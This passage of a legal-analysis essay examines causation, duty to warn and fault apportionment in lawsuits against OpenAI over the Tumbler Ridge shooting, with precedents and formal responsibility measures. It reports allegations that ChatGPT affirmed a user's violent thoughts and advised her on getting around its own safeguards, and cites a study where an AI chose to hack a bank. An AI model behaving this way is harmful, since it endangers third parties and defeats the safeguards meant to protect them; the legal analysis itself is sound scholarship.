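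Too many omissions also count as causes under the but-for test. A neighbour who could have knocked on the door at the right moment, or a teacher who could have asked one more question, might have stopped an attack. Courts therefore ask first who had a legal duty to act. In the United States and Canada, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crimes. The exceptions mostly depend on a special relationship with the victim or the attacker.

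In *Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto Police* (1998), police knew that a serial rapist was attacking women in one neighbourhood and decided not to warn them. An Ontario judge held the police liable to one of the victims, finding that a warning would have led her to take precautions that would probably have prevented the attack. That counterfactual was fairly simple because it depended mainly on one person's response, and she could testify about it. The effect of a warning about Van Rootselaar would have depended on how several people responded, and Van Rootselaar is dead, so she cannot testify about what she would have done.

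### From the first flag to the attack

According to the victims' complaints, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and attack planning". A safety team recommended sending the chats to police, but the company's leaders vetoed this and deactivated the account, Claims Journal reported. According to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, one claim alleges that 12 employees reviewed the conversations and that she was 17 at the time.

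OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting police and didn't, Fortune (2026) reported. It said the chats didn't meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The parties disagree about what the reviewers concluded and why the leaders decided not to alert police. The province's version relies partly on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so it still needs support from testimony or internal documents.

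Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the attack (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

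In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police to the account it banned. The apology suggests he thought, in hindsight, that the company should have alerted them, but it isn't evidence of whether doing so would have prevented the attack. If a British Columbia court heard the case, the province's Apology Act would also stop the plaintiffs from using his letter to prove fault.

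### The lawsuits and the argument about where to hear them

The parents of a badly injured girl sued in March. In April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that 30 more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims.

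British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). To recover the cost of the school, the province has to show that a report would have prevented the shooting. Evidence on how well such reports work in general would be more useful for the order, because it concerns future users.

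The families' complaints claim that a report would have stopped her. They also claim that GPT-4o, the model she used, made her more dangerous by accepting and elaborating on her violent thoughts, as Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes. A jury could accept either claim without the other. If she had decided to attack before she first opened ChatGPT, the claim about GPT-4o would fail, but a report might still have saved eight lives.

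OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, partly because it thinks they belong in British Columbia. It argued that the shooting involves the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also objected that a California court can't compel evidence in Canada, which includes much of the evidence on causation (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

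That complaint is strongest on whether a call to police would have worked. It is weaker on the decision not to call, which OpenAI's current and former employees know most about. The choice of court also affects how much the families could win, because Canadian law limits damages for pain and suffering to less than C$500,000 a person, while California has no such limit for most injury claims.

### Two readings of the same chats

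| Point in dispute | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI responds |
|---|---|---|
| The chats in June 2025 | Staff saw a credible and specific threat to real people | The chats showed no immediate risk that met its threshold |
| Answers about violence | ChatGPT went along with her violent thoughts and didn't direct her to real-world help | It refused more than 1,800 requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times |
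| The update in autumn 2025 | It made violent content easier to get | She disliked the new version and said she would use other AI tools, and her use fell by more than 90% |
| The second account | OpenAI failed to act while she continued the same conversations | It didn't know about the account until after the attack |

OpenAI's figures come from its motion to dismiss, as IT之家 reported it in Chinese. OpenAI chose what to count, and the plaintiffs' quotations are also selective.

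ChatGPT often refused her requests, but the 1,800 refusals don't show how often it complied. If she made 20,000 requests, a hypothetical total, it refused 9% of them. She may also have later obtained some of what it first refused, because Mother Jones reported, according to CP24, that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its own safeguards.

The refusals are ambiguous evidence about whether she would have substituted another source for ChatGPT. Someone who keeps asking after hundreds of refusals is persistent, and persistent people tend to look elsewhere. But she kept returning to ChatGPT, which suggests that for a long time she had no source she liked better. Her searches and purchases in the hour after each refusal would be much more informative than the number of refusals.

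The same 1,800 refusals may weaken OpenAI's defense against the claim that it failed to report the user. Each refusal shows that the system treated a request as unacceptable, so together they make it harder to argue that nothing about this user stood out. Their weight as evidence depends on what ChatGPT was refusing. Judge Corley's ruling mentions alleged requests for violent sexualized fantasies, and many refusals about sex would be weaker evidence of a coming attack than a few about schools.

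The 500 suggestions to seek help, if the count is right, contradict the allegation that ChatGPT didn't direct her to real-world help. They don't show that she followed the advice, or that ChatGPT withheld the material she had asked for when it gave that advice. Advising a user to see a doctor also doesn't alert the doctor. OpenAI cited a similar count in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, saying ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A large count can simply reflect a long and troubled series of conversations, and it doesn't show whether she would have found another chatbot.

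The 90% fall in use is the best of the three figures on substitution, because it measures what she did after saying she would leave. It can't show that another tool gave her what she wanted (see the section on factual cause). It weakens any claim that ChatGPT was encouraging her heavily in the last weeks before the attack, though a tenth of very heavy use can still be a lot of conversation. It has no bearing on the June decision, which came months earlier.

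### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

The plaintiffs' closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and nobody had warned her or her parents.

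The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature wrote the duty into a statute in 1985, and therapists there can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 more that permit therapists to disclose a threat.

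*Tarasoff* is a better precedent for duty than for causation. The parties settled, so no jury decided whether a warning would have saved Tarasoff. The clinicians told the police about Poddar, as the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have done in their case, and he killed her anyway. A direct warning to Tarasoff might have worked better because she could have avoided him.

OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn. A therapist is trained to judge patients and sees a few dozen of them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no professional relationship with any of them. Lior replies that the duty could extend to new relationships, and that in one respect it may fit AI companies more easily, because their users have weaker rights to confidentiality than patients. This argument is slightly uncomfortable because people tell chatbots things they would tell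 a therapist, and disclosing those secrets can still do harm when the law doesn't protect them.

The lack of a named victim is a bigger problem for the families. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unidentified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. California's highest court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours or the police. It doubted that a warning would have achieved much, since the police would have had no duty to act on it. The plaintiffs may have alleged that OpenAI's staff saw a specific threat to "real people" partly to distinguish their case from *Thompson*.

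The families can argue for a duty of care without relying on *Tarasoff*. If ChatGPT's answers made Van Rootselaar more dangerous, OpenAI helped create the risk, and the duty would be easier to establish, as it is for Joshi's claims about ChatGPT's answers. The claim about GPT-4o's design would therefore matter even if the jury thought the design had only a small effect on her.

### The prevention chain

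A report prevents an attack only if several things happen in turn. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that police would have followed up a report with a probability of 0.7. If they followed up, they would have found grounds to act with a probability of 0.4, and if they acted, they would have averted the attack with a probability of 0.6:

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168

The report would have had about a 17% chance of preventing the attack. Each number is an estimate for the case where the earlier steps succeeded and this person would otherwise have attacked. The usual outcome of tips to police is a poor guide here, because most tips are about people who would never have hurt anyone.

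On these numbers the families lose under the but-for test, even if OpenAI was plainly careless. Three equally likely links would each need a probability of about 0.8 for the combined probability to reach 50%. The combined probability also can't exceed that of the weakest link. If the chance of finding grounds is 40%, the combined probability is at most 40%, however diligent the police are.

A simple chain omits the chance that a visit helps even if police find no grounds to act. An officer might speak to a parent, who then locks up the guns or calls a doctor. If that would avert the attack in 20% of such visits, it adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.084, and the total rises to about 25%. Someone arguing for OpenAI will tend to count only one route to prevention, and someone arguing for the families will add more, so both should have to list the routes before they assign any numbers.

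### Evidence for each link

Authorities may not follow up on even a good tip. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. The FBI never passed the tip to its Miami office, and 40 days later he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Tumbler Ridge, however, is a small town, and its police already knew Van Rootselaar. After the shooting, the RCMP's Dwayne McDonald told reporters that officers had visited the home several times over concerns about her mental health. The chance that they would have followed up on a report about her, with pages of her own words attached, was probably above 70%.

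**Grounds for police action.** In 2023, sheriff's deputies in Georgia questioned a 13-year-old, Colt Gray, about online threats to shoot up a school. He denied making them, and the deputies couldn't link him to the account. Prosecutors have charged him with killing four people at Apalachee High School the following year. OpenAI could have given the RCMP stronger evidence of who was using the account than the deputies had. Canadian police can also act without proving a crime. A judge can authorize them to seize guns for safety reasons, and British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets them take someone to a doctor for assessment.

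Police had already used such powers. McDonald said they had seized guns from the home about two years before the attack and later returned them to their lawful owner. Officers who had found grounds before might well have found them again, especially if they had seen the chats, but the earlier seizure didn't keep guns away from her permanently.

**Averting the attack.** Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) studied 21 cases in which Californians obtained court orders to take guns from people who had threatened mass shootings. None of the threatened shootings had taken place by the time of the study. But most threats come to nothing, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't know how many of these shootings would have happened without the orders.

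The long delay is a particular difficulty in Van Rootselaar's case, because whatever police did in June 2025 would have had to remain effective for eight months. The RCMP said early on that the main gun used at the school was not one that officers had seized before, so another search of the home in June might not have found it. The effect of a report about the second account, made closer to the attack, would have had less time to fade. But OpenAI would first have had to detect that account, which adds another step to the causal chain.

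The effect of alerting her family or doctors is harder to assess. OpenAI had no obvious way to know who her doctor was. If she was 17 in June, as one claim alleges, contacting a parent would have been easier to justify than if she had been an adult. Investigators could look at how her family and doctors had responded to earlier crises.

Hindsight can bias testimony about what police would have done. An officer from Tumbler Ridge asked today whether a report would have led to action will find it very hard to say no. Records of what the same detachment did with similar tips in 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence. OpenAI is also in an awkward position, because its best argument on causation is that the police and health services would have failed even if it had called them.

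### What a reasonable provider would have reported

Negligence law compares OpenAI with a reasonable provider that did not know an attack would follow. A provider that reported every alarming chat would report mostly harmless people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will commit an attack in the next year, and its screening flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the rest. Even this implausibly accurate system would send police about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine correct reports.

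Those mistakes can cause harm. Armed officers visiting a frightened or psychotic person can make things worse, and people who fear a report may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts, including thoughts a chatbot might have talked them out of. Each report may also become less likely to prevent an attack as the volume grows, because a police detachment that would probably follow up one report a year from OpenAI may not follow up one every morning.

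Tim Marple, who used to work in the part of OpenAI that looked for threats, told NPR that he wants laws requiring companies to report. Lior favours limiting the duty to conversations that a company's automated systems have already flagged. She warns that a broader duty might tempt companies to stop monitoring to avoid learning anything they would have to act on, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

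The number of flags on an account is a weak basis for such a duty. The complaint against Google over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide alleges that the company's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks. We can't tell how alarming that is without knowing how many harmless users are flagged as often. Human review is more informative. If 12 trained employees read Van Rootselaar's chats and recommended calling the police, as one claim alleges, that removes most of the worry about false alarms, because OpenAI had already done the filtering. If the reviewers disagreed, or had recommended calls in hundreds of cases where no violence followed, OpenAI's decision not to call is much easier to defend. Records of their past recommendations, and of what those users went on to do, would be some of the most useful documents in the litigation.

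Privacy affects what a provider reports as well as whether it reports at all. A reasonable provider might have sent a name, a short summary and the worst passages, and withheld months of conversation about her health. The prevention chain should then start from that limited report, which might have given police less reason to act than the full log would have.

### Loss of chance

Under a theory called loss of chance, the families could argue that OpenAI deprived the victims of a 17% chance of survival and should pay for that. If the full damages for a death were $10 million, a court that accepted this theory would award 17% of them, or $1.7 million. Under the but-for test, the court would award nothing.

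Loss of chance is most attractive when the same failure happens repeatedly. If a company carelessly failed to report 100 attackers, and each report had a 17% chance of working, its carelessness caused about 17 attacks. Under the but-for test, it would pay for none of them. If the chance were 51%, it would pay for all 100, though it caused only about 51. Loss of chance gets the total damages about right in both cases. The objection is that it would make companies and individuals pay for many harms they probably didn't cause, based on percentages that are often little better than guesses. The objection is strong here because nobody has good data for any of the three links.

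Many American states accept the loss-of-chance theory in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed for years to diagnose a man's stomach cancer, and the highest court in Massachusetts allowed damages for the 37.5% chance of survival he had lost. The court limited its decision to medical malpractice, where doctors have survival statistics for thousands of similar patients and patients pay them to improve their odds.

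Outside medicine, courts have mostly refused to apply loss of chance. In *Hardy v. Southwestern Bell* (1996), a woman couldn't reach the emergency services when her husband had a heart attack, because a rush for concert tickets had overloaded the telephone network. The Oklahoma Supreme Court declined to extend loss of chance to her suit against the telephone company. The case is uncomfortably close to the families' own, because in both the company's alleged fault is that a call for help never got through.

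There are exceptions. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't turn back to search for a missing sailor, and a federal appeals court held that a reasonable possibility of rescue was enough to establish causation. But the captain owed his crew a strong duty that OpenAI didn't owe to schoolchildren in British Columbia. English courts go further where the outcome depended on what a third party would have done. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a client whose solicitors gave careless advice can recover damages for losing a substantial chance that the other side would have agreed to better terms. Losing a chance that police would have acted looks a lot like this, but the rule covers financial loss and English judges haven't extended it to personal injury.

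The theory would probably fail wherever the Tumbler Ridge suits are heard. A California appeals court rejected it even for medical negligence in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), and Canadian courts have generally done the same. The families will therefore need evidence that a report would more likely than not have stopped her, which requires every step between the report and that outcome to have been much more likely than in the illustration.

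## Dividing responsibility among attacker, developer and others

Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, a 17% chance of prevention would mean liability for 17% of the damages. Not every estimate of an AI system's contribution can be treated this way. The claim that a chatbot was "10% of the cause" of an attack is ambiguous, because the 10% could be a share of the causation, the fault or the damages, and these can differ widely for the same attack.

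In an earlier illustration, a chatbot raised an attacker's chance of causing the harm from 50% to 60%, and the probability that the attack depended on its help was anywhere from 17% to 83%. In the same case, a jury could correctly find the company 20% at fault, and the law might then make it pay 20% of the damages or all of them.

Shares of causation are harder to define than shares of fault or damages, because causes often work only in combination. When a bomb depends on both chemicals and instructions, asking what fraction of the explosion came from the instructions is like asking what fraction of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Fault is a judgement about how badly each party behaved, though juries may also consider how much each contributed to the harm. A share of damages is the amount a party has to pay.

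### From fault to money

Most American states use comparative fault, in which the jury assigns a percentage of fault to each responsible party, including the victim if she was careless. Lawyers call this apportionment. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything she is owed from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the other defendants' shares.

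Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. The rich defendant pays $1,000 under several liability but may have to pay $99,000 under joint and several liability.

In 1971 a woman was driving on a Walt Disney World ride when her fiancé hit her car from behind. A jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, but the trial court ordered Disney to pay 86% of her damages under joint and several liability, according to PastPaperHero's *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood*. Florida's legislature has since replaced that rule with several liability for most negligence cases.

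After a violent attack, the attacker is usually dead, in prison or unable to pay, so the choice between several liability and joint and several liability often matters more than the percentages of fault. If a jury found OpenAI 10% at fault for a death in Tumbler Ridge, the family would collect a tenth of the damages from the company under several liability and all of them under joint and several liability.

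### A negligent company and a deliberate killer

A jury can compare two careless drivers because both did the same kind of thing wrong. Comparing a careless company with a murderer is much harder, and a jury that tries may put nearly all the fault on the murderer. The more obviously dangerous a user was, the more careless the company was to help him, yet the company's share of the fault may perversely shrink because his grows.

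Florida's main precedent is the state Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald*. An unknown gunman had shot Lawrence McDonald in the parking lot of a Jacksonville Wal-Mart. The trial judge left the gunman off the verdict form, and the jury divided the fault between Wal-Mart (75%) and the shopping centre's owner (25%).

The Supreme Court approved. Florida's apportionment law excludes any action "based upon an intentional tort", and the judges held that McDonald's suit was one, even though he was suing over poor security. They thought it "irrational" to let a company reduce its liability because of the crime its security should have guarded against.

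In 2023 the Florida legislature partly reversed that rule. For claims filed after 24 March 2023, juries must consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the injury, including the criminal, according to Jimerson Firm's *Florida Tort Reform and Negligent Security Law* (2026). But the Florida Senate's *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties* (2025) covers only suits against those who own, lease out, operate or manage property, brought by people injured while lawfully on the property.

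OpenAI didn't run the student union where Ikner allegedly killed Chabba, so the 2023 change probably doesn't help it against Joshi. The general law, set out in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), still excludes actions based on an intentional tort. In *Stellas v. Alamo Rent-A-Car* (1997), published by FindLaw, the court applied the *Merrill Crossings* rule to a car-rental company, so the rule isn't limited to property owners. Joshi therefore has a good argument that Ikner's fault shouldn't reduce what OpenAI pays. OpenAI can reply that, unlike a shop with its customers, it had no duty to protect Chabba from criminals.

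Even if Joshi wins that argument, OpenAI could ask the jury to assign fault to other careless people. In *Hennis v. City Tropics Bistro, Inc.* (2009), a man hurt in a brawl sued a nightclub over its security. The jury put 25% of the fault on the club, 15% on the injured man and 60% on his friend. Nobody asked the jury to consider the man who had hit him with a handgun. The Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the division. OpenAI might try to blame whoever let Ikner get the guns, but it would have to prove that person's fault.

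California includes the attacker when dividing fault for an attack. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (California Court of Appeal, 1991), a gunman attacked a man in the parking lot of a badly lit bar. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the gunman, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim. Under a measure that California voters passed in 1986, defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own percentage of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

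The bar, which was 20% at fault, therefore owed 95% of the $122,500 in economic losses and 20% of the $250,000 in non-economic losses, a total of $166,375, or about 45% of all losses. The victim argued that the measure shouldn't apply when another wrongdoer had acted intentionally. The judges found it inconceivable that voters had wanted a careless defendant to pay more merely because the other wrongdoer's conduct was worse.

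Other states go further in the defendant's favour. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a jury must assign fault to the criminal as well as to the careless property owner, and that the owner pays only its own share. The court declined to adopt section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment, which makes someone who failed to protect a victim from a specific risk of intentional harm liable for the attacker's share as well. The Colorado Supreme Court also requires juries to divide fault between negligent and intentional wrongdoers. According to Bublick's *The End Game of Tort Reform*, most courts in 2003 did not compare intentional and negligent fault by percentages.

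The next table applies four of these rules to an invented case. The damages are $2 million for economic losses and $8 million for non-economic losses. The jury would put 80% of the fault on the killer, who has no money, and 20% on the company.

| Rule | What the company pays |
|---|---|
| Indiana: several liability, with the killer included | $2 million |
| California: all the economic losses and a share of the rest | $3.6 million |
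| Florida under *Merrill Crossings*: the killer left off the form and nobody else at fault | $10 million |
| Restatement section 14 | $10 million |

The best argument for the last two rules is that somebody has to bear the killer's share, and a careless company has a weaker claim to avoid it than a bereaved family. The argument is more persuasive if staff knew a user was planning an attack than if a chatbot answered one ambiguous question. A company that was barely careless would still pay the full $10 million.

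These rules also complicate OpenAI's attempt to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada. British Columbia's Negligence Act generally makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable to a victim who wasn't at fault. OpenAI would benefit from Canada's limit on damages for pain and suffering, but if it were found 10% at fault, it could still have to pay all the damages up to that limit.

Even when a court assigns part of the responsibility to the killer, the other party's share can be large. In 2017 a former airman, Devin Kelley, attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force had failed to report his domestic violence conviction, which would have barred him from buying guns, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting* (2022). Courthouse News reported that a federal judge put 60% of the responsibility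 on the Air Force and 40% on Kelley, partly because the Air Force knew more about him than anyone else did. The government appealed and later settled for $144.5 million.

Families from Tumbler Ridge can cite that case because it also concerns a failure to report a dangerous person. But the Air Force had a clear duty to report the conviction, while OpenAI denies that it had a duty to report Van Rootselaar. The difference between 60% in Texas and 20% in San Diego suggests that the law gives little guidance on choosing the percentages.

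### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Formal measures of responsibility might make these percentages less arbitrary. In 2004 Halpern and another computer scientist, Hana Chockler, proposed scoring each suspected cause from 0 to 1. A cause scores 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of facts that would have to change before the harm depended on it, and anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

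In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch before any other single vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

In the invented case of the chatbots Alder and Birch, suppose both answered the killer and no web page had the information. The woman's death would depend on Alder's answer only if Birch hadn't answered. That is one change to the case, so each answer scores 1/2. If ten chatbots had answered, each answer would score 1/10.

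The result is less helpful to the company when only Alder answered and Birch was available but unused. As in the Halpern-Pearl test, the analyst can assume that unused alternatives stay unused. No fact then has to change, so Alder's answer scores 1 even though it fails the but-for test.

The killer's decision to attack also scores 1, so the scores aren't shares of a total and can't be used to divide damages. They also don't measure how substantial the help was. A detailed plan and a train time would both score 1 if the attack depended on each of them.

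Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over everything the party thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely the party thought it was. Suppose a company believed there was a 1 in 500 chance that a user would kill someone with its assistant's answer, and that the answer's degree of responsibility would then be 1. The company's degree of blame is 0.002. The degree of blame is closer to negligence than the degree of responsibility is, because it depends on what the company believed. But negligence also depends on what the company should have known and how easily it could have refused, and a jury couldn't use 0.002 as a percentage of fault.

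### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised another measure for dividing the gains from cooperation. The parties join one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds when it joins. That amount can depend on who has already joined, so a party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

Suppose the probability of the harm is 0.50 with the attacker alone, 0.60 with the attacker and the chatbot together, and zero with the chatbot alone.

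| Order of joining | Attacker adds | Chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, then chatbot | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot, then attacker | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The averages add up to the full 0.60, of which the attacker's share is about 92% and the chatbot's about 8%. If the probability with the attacker alone were only 0.19, as in the earlier illustration of someone with few other sources, the chatbot's share would be 34%. With only these two parties, that share can't exceed half, because a chatbot can't commit the attack alone.

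The Shapley value deals fairly well with companies that blame each other. Suppose an attacker has a 0.30 probability of carrying out an attack alone and 0.60 with help from either of two equally good chatbots, and that using both adds nothing. Either company can truthfully say that its refusal would have made no difference. Each chatbot adds 0.30 in one of the six orders in which the attacker and chatbots could join, so the Shapley value gives each chatbot 0.05 and the attacker the remaining 0.50.

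A court might still reject this method, mainly because it ignores intention. If the first example also includes the shop that sold the attacker his gun, and he could have done nothing without the shop, the attacker and the shop get about 0.283 each and the chatbot gets 0.033. The attacker's share falls from 92% to 47% although nothing about the attack has changed, and the shop is given as much responsibility as he is, even though it may have broken no law.

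The same example shows how much the result depends on who is on the list. A company's lawyer could reduce the company's share by adding the phone manufacturer, the road builder and anyone else whose help was necessary. The law avoids this by assigning fault only to parties that did something wrong, but deciding which parties did wrong requires a judgement outside the formula.

The usual objections to loss of chance would also apply, since the company would pay 8% of the damages based on speculative probabilities. The Shapley value might be more useful to several companies that have agreed to settle and need to divide the payment among themselves.

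### How people assign blame

Experiments on blame are a better guide than Shapley values to what juries might do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the US to read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. In one experiment with about 160 participants, different groups read different versions of the story, and each participant rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

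When the user told the AI to hack the bank, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62. When he asked it only to make money quickly and the AI chose the crime, they rated the AI higher, by 80 to 51. The ratings are not shares, since 82 and 62 add up to more than 100.

Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user ordered the hacking, the estimates were similar, at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI. Participants still rated the user as much more of a cause, so these estimates alone can't explain their causal ratings. Who intended the harm may likewise influence a juror told to apply the but-for test.

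Another experiment swapped the roles. When the AI told a man to hack the bank and he did it, participants rated him at 84 and the AI at 56. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose to hack the bank, the ratings were 93 and 27. These versions are more like a chatbot encouraging an attacker, because a human commits the crime. They suggest that jurors would blame the attacker more than the chatbot, but would blame the chatbot more for urging a specific crime than for making a vague suggestion.

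Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story. Its tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but it released the AI anyway to beat competitors. The malicious user scored 86, the developer 78 and the AI 54. The difference between the user and the developer was not statistically significant for causation, although participants blamed the user more. This is encouraging for families who can show that a company ignored a warning. However, the developer in the story clearly ignored one, whereas OpenAI disputes much of what its staff allegedly knew.

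Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors divide fault when they want to blame an AI but the law doesn't allow it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases about accidental harm, involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Of the 190 who passed a check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again, this time among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

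One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Adding the AI's share to the company's would have brought the company to 55%. Instead, when dividing the fault without the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user.

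The 73% figure assumes that the company should take on all the blame assigned to the AI. Some jurors may simply have scaled up the other three percentages until they added up to 100. Compared with proportional scaling, blame shifted towards the victim or user in only 26 of 95 responses (27%). The smaller figure is better evidence that jurors were changing their minds about the people involved.

Any such shift would matter more in California than in Florida. If a California jury moved ChatGPT's share of responsibility to a dead attacker, the family would lose part of its non-economic damages. In Florida, jurors couldn't move the blame to the attacker because he isn't on the verdict form under *Merrill Crossings*.

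Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about rules such as joint and several liability and showed them how their percentages would affect the payments. Only 10 of 258 responses from these participants crossed a threshold that changed who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 from people who hadn't learned about the rules. One participant raised a company's fault from 10% to the 51% needed to make it liable for the full damages. Most jurors apparently don't adjust their findings to get money to the victim, although more might do so if the case involved a murdered child rather than a leaked manuscript.

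Neither study involved violence. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the AI usually committed the crime itself, and in Nguyen's, everyone caused harm by accident. Participants also decided online, without lawyers' arguments or jury deliberation. The results can help predict which arguments might influence a jury, but not what percentages of responsibility it would assign in a case like Joshi's.

### Proposals based on design and control

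In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes dividing liability by tracing the human choices behind an AI's output. Someone chooses the system's objective, someone trains it, someone deploys it with particular safeguards, a user writes the prompts, and someone should monitor for harm afterwards. Each party's share depends on how specifically it intended the output and how well it could have foreseen the harm.

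Hilbert's examples include a chatbot that doesn't flag a prompt about a school shooting followed by searches for a particular school and local gun shops. If the company that built the chat service had cut the chatbot's memory between messages and omitted safeguards, he would shift responsibility from the model's developer to that company. This is a sensible way to divide liability between two companies, but it helps less with ChatGPT, because OpenAI both develops the model and runs the service.

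Dividing responsibility between OpenAI and the attacker is harder. Hilbert's framework traces responsibility for what a chatbot wrote, but a shooting also requires somebody to act on it. If the allegations are true, his criteria would give Ikner a larger share than OpenAI, because an attacker intends the harm far more specifically than a company does, but they can't determine whether OpenAI's share should be 2% or 40%. Hilbert acknowledges that the shares are still unsettled when many parties contribute, and suggests borrowing from American pollution law, under which each polluter has to prove that it should pay less.

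In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) relies more on the record of the conversation, which courts would use to determine who controlled the harmful step and whether it was part of what the user had authorized. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Because he never approved the sponsorship, the developer or the company running the agent might be liable for failing to require his confirmation.

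That test works poorly for an attack. A chatbot that helps a murderer exactly as he asked has done only what he authorized, and the person who needed protection wasn't part of the conversation. Treating the chatbot as a tool under the murderer's control could leave the company with too little responsibility, although Yao would still apply ordinary product-liability law to a defective tool.

Yao's approach is better suited to encouragement. If the complete record showed that ChatGPT had introduced new delusions that Soelberg never suggested, Yao might call this "autonomous drift" and hold the developer strictly liable. If ChatGPT had only repeated what he already believed, the case for strict liability would be much weaker. But finding the developer liable for the drift doesn't determine how much of the killing to attribute to it.

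Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when a careless user can't pay. But they limit the proposal to unintentional conduct, so it wouldn't make a company pay a murderer's share. A legislature that wanted companies to pay that share would need a rule closer to section 14 of the Restatement.

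A new European Union directive covers defective products, including software, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, as Nguyen and colleagues note. It also prevents a company from reducing its liability on the grounds that someone else's act contributed to the damage. A victim would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

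According to Yao, California has a narrower law, AB 316, which stops companies from using an AI's autonomy as a complete defence. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was more at fault. So OpenAI couldn't escape liability by claiming that ChatGPT acted on its own, but it could ask a Californian jury to put most of the fault on the killer.

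## Keeping records that make attribution possible

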